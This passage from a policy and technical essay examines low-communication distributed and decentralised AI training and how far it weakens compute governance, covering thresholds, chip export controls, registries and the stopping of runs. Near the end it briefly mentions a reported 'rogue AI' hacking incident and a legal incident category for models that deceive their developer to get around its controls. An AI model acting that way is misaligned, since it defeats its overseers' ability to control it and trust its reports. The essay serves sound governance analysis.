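### Why quality falls as replicas are added

Covenant-72B needed only about 17 replicas at a time. A much larger pool would need either more replicas or bigger ones, and in the 2025 experiments each additional replica reduced quality somewhat. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) found that replicas drifting apart between exchanges is probably not the main cause. In its test, 64 replicas trained a 178-million-parameter model and averaged their weights after every step, which left no time for drift. With AdamW as the inner optimiser, loss was still 9.6%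 higher than with data-parallel training, compared with 11.4% higher when the replicas synchronised every 30 steps and used an outer optimiser.

Most of the penalty comes instead from the order of averaging and optimisation. Data-parallel training averages the gradients before passing them through the optimiser, whereas DiLoCo passes each replica's gradient through the optimiser first and then averages the results. The order makes no difference for plain gradient descent. But AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and this estimate is larger for a replica that sees only a small share of the batch, because its gradients are noisier.

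Suppose a weight has a true gradient of 1 and, in data-parallel training, noise with a variance of 1. In an idealised version of AdamW, the average step is 1/√(1+1), or about 0.71. If 16 replicas split the same batch, each has 16 times the noise variance, and the average step falls to 1/√(1+16), or about 0.24. A higher learning rate could make up for this if all weights slowed equally. But for a weight with a noise variance of 0.01, the average step falls only from about 1.00 to 0.93, so splitting the batch slows some weights far more than others.

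Belilovsky and colleagues distinguish this distortion of the average step from random error. Random error is worst when the replicas' noise is concentrated in a few directions, so optimisers that spread the noise evenly should tolerate more replicas. Two of them, SOAP and SPlus, rotate the weights into coordinates where the noise is roughly uncorrelated, then even out its size. Muon evens out each update but does not guarantee that the noise across updates is even. The table shows results for a 512-million-parameter model that synchronised every 30 steps.

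| Inner optimiser | Data-parallel loss | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

The last column compares each optimiser with its own data-parallel result, which makes SPlus look better than it should. A developer with a single cluster would choose SOAP, and SPlus with 96 replicas is 3.9% worse than data-parallel SOAP. By the conversion from the 2025 scaling laws, this is like losing a little over half the compute. SPlus with 96 replicas is still much better than AdamW, the optimiser used in most DiLoCo work.

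Changing how the system combines the replicas also helps. Horoi and colleagues borrowed a rule from model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Their method, IsoLoCo, takes the averaged change to each weight matrix and gives all its directions equal strength, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. With 128 replicas and 178 million parameters, IsoLoCo's loss was 9.7% above that of data-parallel training, compared with 16.5% for DiLoCo. At 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, the figures were 3.2% and 8.7%. But the advantage shrinks when replicas synchronize less often, as they must over slow links. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 but only 0.6% lower at H = 240.

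A simpler change is to make AdamW's running estimate cover more steps as the number of replicas grows, so that it still reflects the same number of tokens. Belilovsky and colleagues report that this helps every method they tried it on. How much it helps ordinary DiLoCo is unclear. With the change, their AdamW run with 64 replicas at 178 million parameters reached a loss of 3.208, while Horoi and colleagues reached 3.195 without it in a very similar setup.

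No published test of these methods has used dozens of replicas on a model with 1 billion or more parameters, so their value for frontier models is a guess. Encouragingly, the penalty was smaller at 512 million parameters than at 178 million for all four optimisers in the table. Some of that improvement may come from the larger model's total batch, which was four times as big. With 96 replicas, each processed about 21,000 tokens per step, compared with about 393,000 for each Covenant-72B replica. If the penalty comes mostly from giving each replica a small share of the batch, large runs with large batches can use more replicas than the small experiments suggest.

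### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less training compute than the largest commercial runs. It found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and the largest commercial runs about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around the end of 2030. Epoch AI doubted that decentralised training would catch up this decade.

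In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for the largest models of 2025. If frontier compute grew fivefold again in 2026, the largest models would now use about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which was reported 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if 20-fold growth had continued, there would be a much larger project by now.

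This is difficult because of the number of chips involved. An average of 17 contributors with eight GPUs each comes to about 135 GPUs, and at the reported pace, the main phase of training would have taken around 80 days. Using 1,000 times the compute in the same period would require about 135,000 such GPUs, or 17,000 replicas of the same size. The largest published experiment on replica count used 128. Pooled training could grow that much only if the contributors were large data centres. A single company doing distributed training doesn't face this limit, because it can put tens of thousands of chips in each replica.

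### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

These comparisons concern pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve how well it reasons and carries out tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which are independent of each other.

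A machine that only generates attempts downloads the current weights, works through problems and sends back text, so it doesn't need to exchange gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas each Covenant-72B replica sent 2 gigabytes per round even after compression. The machine also needs less memory, because it does not store the optimiser's state. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, while training the model takes roughly 320 gigabytes.

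The main overhead is distributing new weights. Downloading 64 gigabytes at 500 megabits a second takes 17 minutes, but the machine can meanwhile keep generating attempts with slightly outdated weights. A slow or unreliable machine just contributes fewer attempts. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which started from an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

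Some of the work stays concentrated. A group of well-connected chips still has to turn the scored attempts into weight updates, unless the project uses DiLoCo for that step too. Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. A decentralised project can download an open-weight model that someone else pre-trained in a large cluster.

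## Which assumptions of compute governance still hold

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centres and computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because of four properties. It is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide, excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up their speed. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. Many proposals further assume that a government can order someone to stop a training run. DiLoCo weakens some of these assumptions much more than others, and the effect depends on whether training is distributed (under one organisation) or decentralised (on pooled chips).

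### Detecting a run

The argument that AI supercomputers are detectable rests on their physical size. One can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes, so it needs a large building, cooling, permits and a grid connection. But satellite images show only that a data centre exists. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and that outsiders need reports from the owner to learn what runs inside. So even when training happened in one place, outsiders could identify where a large run might be happening but could not confirm that it was.

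With distributed training, a site's size no longer indicates the size of the run, but the sites can still be very large. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would use an average of about 435 megawatts at each of its 23 sites. Sastry and colleagues say the type of data centre that trained GPT-4 probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. An observer could probably find all 23 sites, but would struggle to tell which of them were training the same model.

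Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that connecting the training sites would take large fibre projects, which are easy to track. That argument is weaker now because low-communication methods need much less bandwidth and some of the cable already exists.

Decentralised training leaves far less for satellite imagery to reveal. So far, regulators have been able to learn about it from public information instead. Covenant-72B, for example, let anyone with suitable hardware join, and its team published the results. Regulators can't count on future projects being as open.

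Ansari warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This seems too pessimistic for the largest companies, since each of their sites would still be a conspicuous industrial facility. The warning is more plausible for models well behind the frontier.

### Counting compute under the law

Regulators can measure either the capacity of a developer's hardware or the total arithmetic that went into a model. The main thresholds now in law use the total. If site *i* runs *n* chips with a peak speed of *p* FLOP a second, at utilisation *u* for *t* seconds, the training compute across all sites is

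$$C = \sum_i n_i\,p_i\,u_i\,t_i$$

A developer's duties depend on the total compute used for training, whether the chips sit in one building or ten. Using more sites makes that total harder for outsiders to check. The developer knows how much compute each site used, but an outsider who misses a site will get a total that is too low.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and models in this category carry extra duties. More than 30 models had passed that threshold by May 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Epoch AI. The EU published a regulation amending the Act in its Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation delays many of the rules for high-risk systems and gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role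 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but it leaves the rules for general-purpose models in place (DLA Piper, 2026).

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law is in force, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes basic choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

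SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify whom the law covers, which is harder when training is distributed.

No known decentralised run comes close to the EU or California compute threshold. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU figure and a two-hundredth of California's. If the largest decentralised runs grow fivefold a year from that level, they will pass the EU threshold around the start of 2028 and California's in mid-2029. At the 20-fold annual rate that Epoch AI found earlier, they would pass the EU threshold in spring 2027 and California's in late 2027.

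It is less clear who would then be responsible. SB 53 places its duties on a person who has used or intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. This fits a company and probably a pooled project with a coordinator, but not a project where each contributor supplies a small share and nobody is in charge. The law's civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue limit.

An earlier US rule depended much more on chips being in one place. The 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters, but only those in a single data centre, as Sastry and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

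### Restricting access to chips

The assumptions that chips are excludable and that their supply chain is concentrated hold up best, because neither depends on where the chips are. Splitting a run among more replicas takes extra compute to reach the same loss, so a developer needs more chips. Developers using DiLoCo also still depend on the same few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues found that TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced.

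For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. They also expect large cloud companies to keep their lead, since these companies can quickly adopt any decentralised training method that beats their own.

Some chips do get past export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But this enforcement failure would exist without DiLoCo.

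Decentralised training would weaken exclusion more if it could use the consumer chips people already own. Kryś and colleagues point to Folding@home, a volunteer protein-folding project that had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but caution that AI training is a very different kind of work. Covenant-72B required data-centre chips, which are subject to the same supply bottleneck as everyone else's.

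One proposed control does depend on training in a single cluster. Sastry and colleagues described limiting the speed of links between chips, so that buyers could use small groups of chips but could not efficiently join thousands. Ansari cites researchers who doubt the value of such limits now that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Fast links still matter inside each replica, though. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the links within a server and the speed of chips' memory.

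### Stopping a run

An order to stop a training run is addressed to the people running it, so it hardly matters how many sites the run uses. Shutting down one site might not end the run, since systems such as Decoupled DiLoCo keep training when a replica drops out. But the company can halt all of its sites, and a court can penalise it if it refuses.

This assumption is weakest for decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks in which machines join without anyone's approval, coordinate directly and carry on when some of them leave. Such a run would have no off switch and nobody clearly accountable for it. When they wrote in 2025, no training protocol was fully decentralised, although some projects were aiming for it. Covenant-72B still relied on a validator to choose which contributions to accept. Today's projects therefore have organisers who could receive an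 order, but governments might have to cooperate to stop contributors in several countries.

Authorities may also be able to act after a model is trained, because serving a large open-weight model to many users still takes specialised chips, usually in clusters. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers are working on peer-to-peer ways of running models, which could remove that point of control too.

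### How worried governments should be

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim, who co-authored the 2024 paper on computing power, and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the fears are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

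Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about everyone else. A malicious customer could split a training run across cloud providers, each of which would see only part of it. Decentralised training could also spread advanced capabilities to many more people, especially if the companies that now release open-weight models stop doing so. They don't take a position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, and say that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve.

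The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to compute thresholds themselves. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as compute gets cheaper. But a higher threshold can miss capable models, because developers also learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. By Ball's account, 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Training across data centres also makes it harder for a government to see how much compute a developer has used in total.

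Ball's main example is a rule requiring data centres to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute. Such a rule can miss a training run that uses several facilities. This objection applies less to the AI Act and SB 53, which count all the compute used to train a model, although a regulator still has to find out the total. Ball was not very worried that leading companies would hide their compute, and doubted that training would ever spread across millions of personal devices.

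Rahman's modelling study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) concludes that developers could cross existing thresholds without large clusters, and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

Much of this disagreement depends on which models governments want to oversee. Sastry and colleagues point out that reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper each year, while reaching the frontier gets more expensive. Heim and Pilz have the stronger case if the goal is to oversee the most capable models, since pooled runs are still far behind the frontier. But Ball is right that compute thresholds will become less useful for catching every model above a fixed level of danger. That would happen without DiLoCo, but decentralised training could speed it up.

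A shift towards reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out, could weaken Heim and Pilz's case. Transformer notes that the shift might remove the need for the large facilities and fibre projects that are now easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was highly uncertain.

### What oversight could rest on besides cluster size

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip. Because it would count chips by owner instead of by building, it could show that a company had enough for a frontier run even if they were spread over 20 sites. It would not show what the chips were used for or who was renting them, and it would lose track of smuggled ones. If a decentralised run used chips from many small owners, the registry would show no obvious connection between them. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in 2024, but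 no government is known to have set one up by late 2026.

Location verification checks whether exported chips are where they should be. In the most promising version, trusted servers send a signal to a chip and time the reply. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that only this method and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough, as Tavenner reports. In their simulations of over 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers also warn that timed signals have serious limitations. Neither method reveals what a chip is computing, so neither would detect a distributed training run on chips at approved locations.

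The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers chips that are exported or moved within foreign countries, but not those that stay in the United States. It gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

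Information sharing among cloud providers most directly addresses training runs split between them. Each provider sees only its own customers, but combined records could show that one customer was renting large amounts of compute from several providers at once. This would miss companies that train in their own data centres and volunteers who use their own machines. It would also give more organisations access to sensitive commercial information. Transformer says a government could create such a programme, but none is known to have done so by late 2026. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers identify certain customers, but this alone would not combine the providers' records.

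Whistleblower protection can help bring out information that hardware monitoring can't detect. An employee may know that several sites are training one model, how much compute it has used and whether the company has described its risks honestly. California adopted such protection in SB 53, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only manages data centres might not qualify, although the law preserves other employees' existing rights to report violations. Volunteers in a decentralised run are not employees, so the new protections would not cover them.

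Duties on developers are the most widely adopted of these alternatives. California, New York and Illinois, like the EU, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These duties can reveal how a company assesses and manages its risks, which a count of its chips cannot. They work equally well whether a company trains at one site or ten, but they depend heavily on honest reporting. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes liable for it.

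Even honest companies report only what the law requires. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

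For distributed training by known companies, these duties are the best place to start, with a registry or inspections to check what the companies report. All of these measures are harder to apply to decentralised training. Governments might have to rely on the projects' organisers and the cloud companies that host contributors, and prepare for some capable models to spread anyway.

### The case for decentralised training

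Governments also have reasons not to suppress decentralised training, whose supporters want to make AI development less dependent on a few large companies. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if developers can divide the work into parts that suit consumer hardware. Ball makes a similar point about universities, most of which have no more than a few hundred chips for all their researchers. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to AI companies.

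They also think decentralised training could make more data usable. Hospitals, carmakers and others hold far more information than they are willing to hand to an AI developer. With decentralised training, each owner could train on its own data and share only the model updates. This could also help countries cooperate on a model without moving data across borders.

It is less certain how far the technology would spread power. Few people own the hardware that Covenant-72B required, and large companies can use the same methods with far more chips. A project that pools hardware may give its members a good model of their own without closing the gap with frontier models.

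Compute governance can concentrate power too. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to suppress dissent, or that companies could use the rules to their own advantage. They recommend exempting small-scale computing. A government that followed this advice would not regulate most small decentralised projects, but would need to revisit the exemption if pooled runs came near the thresholds for large developers.
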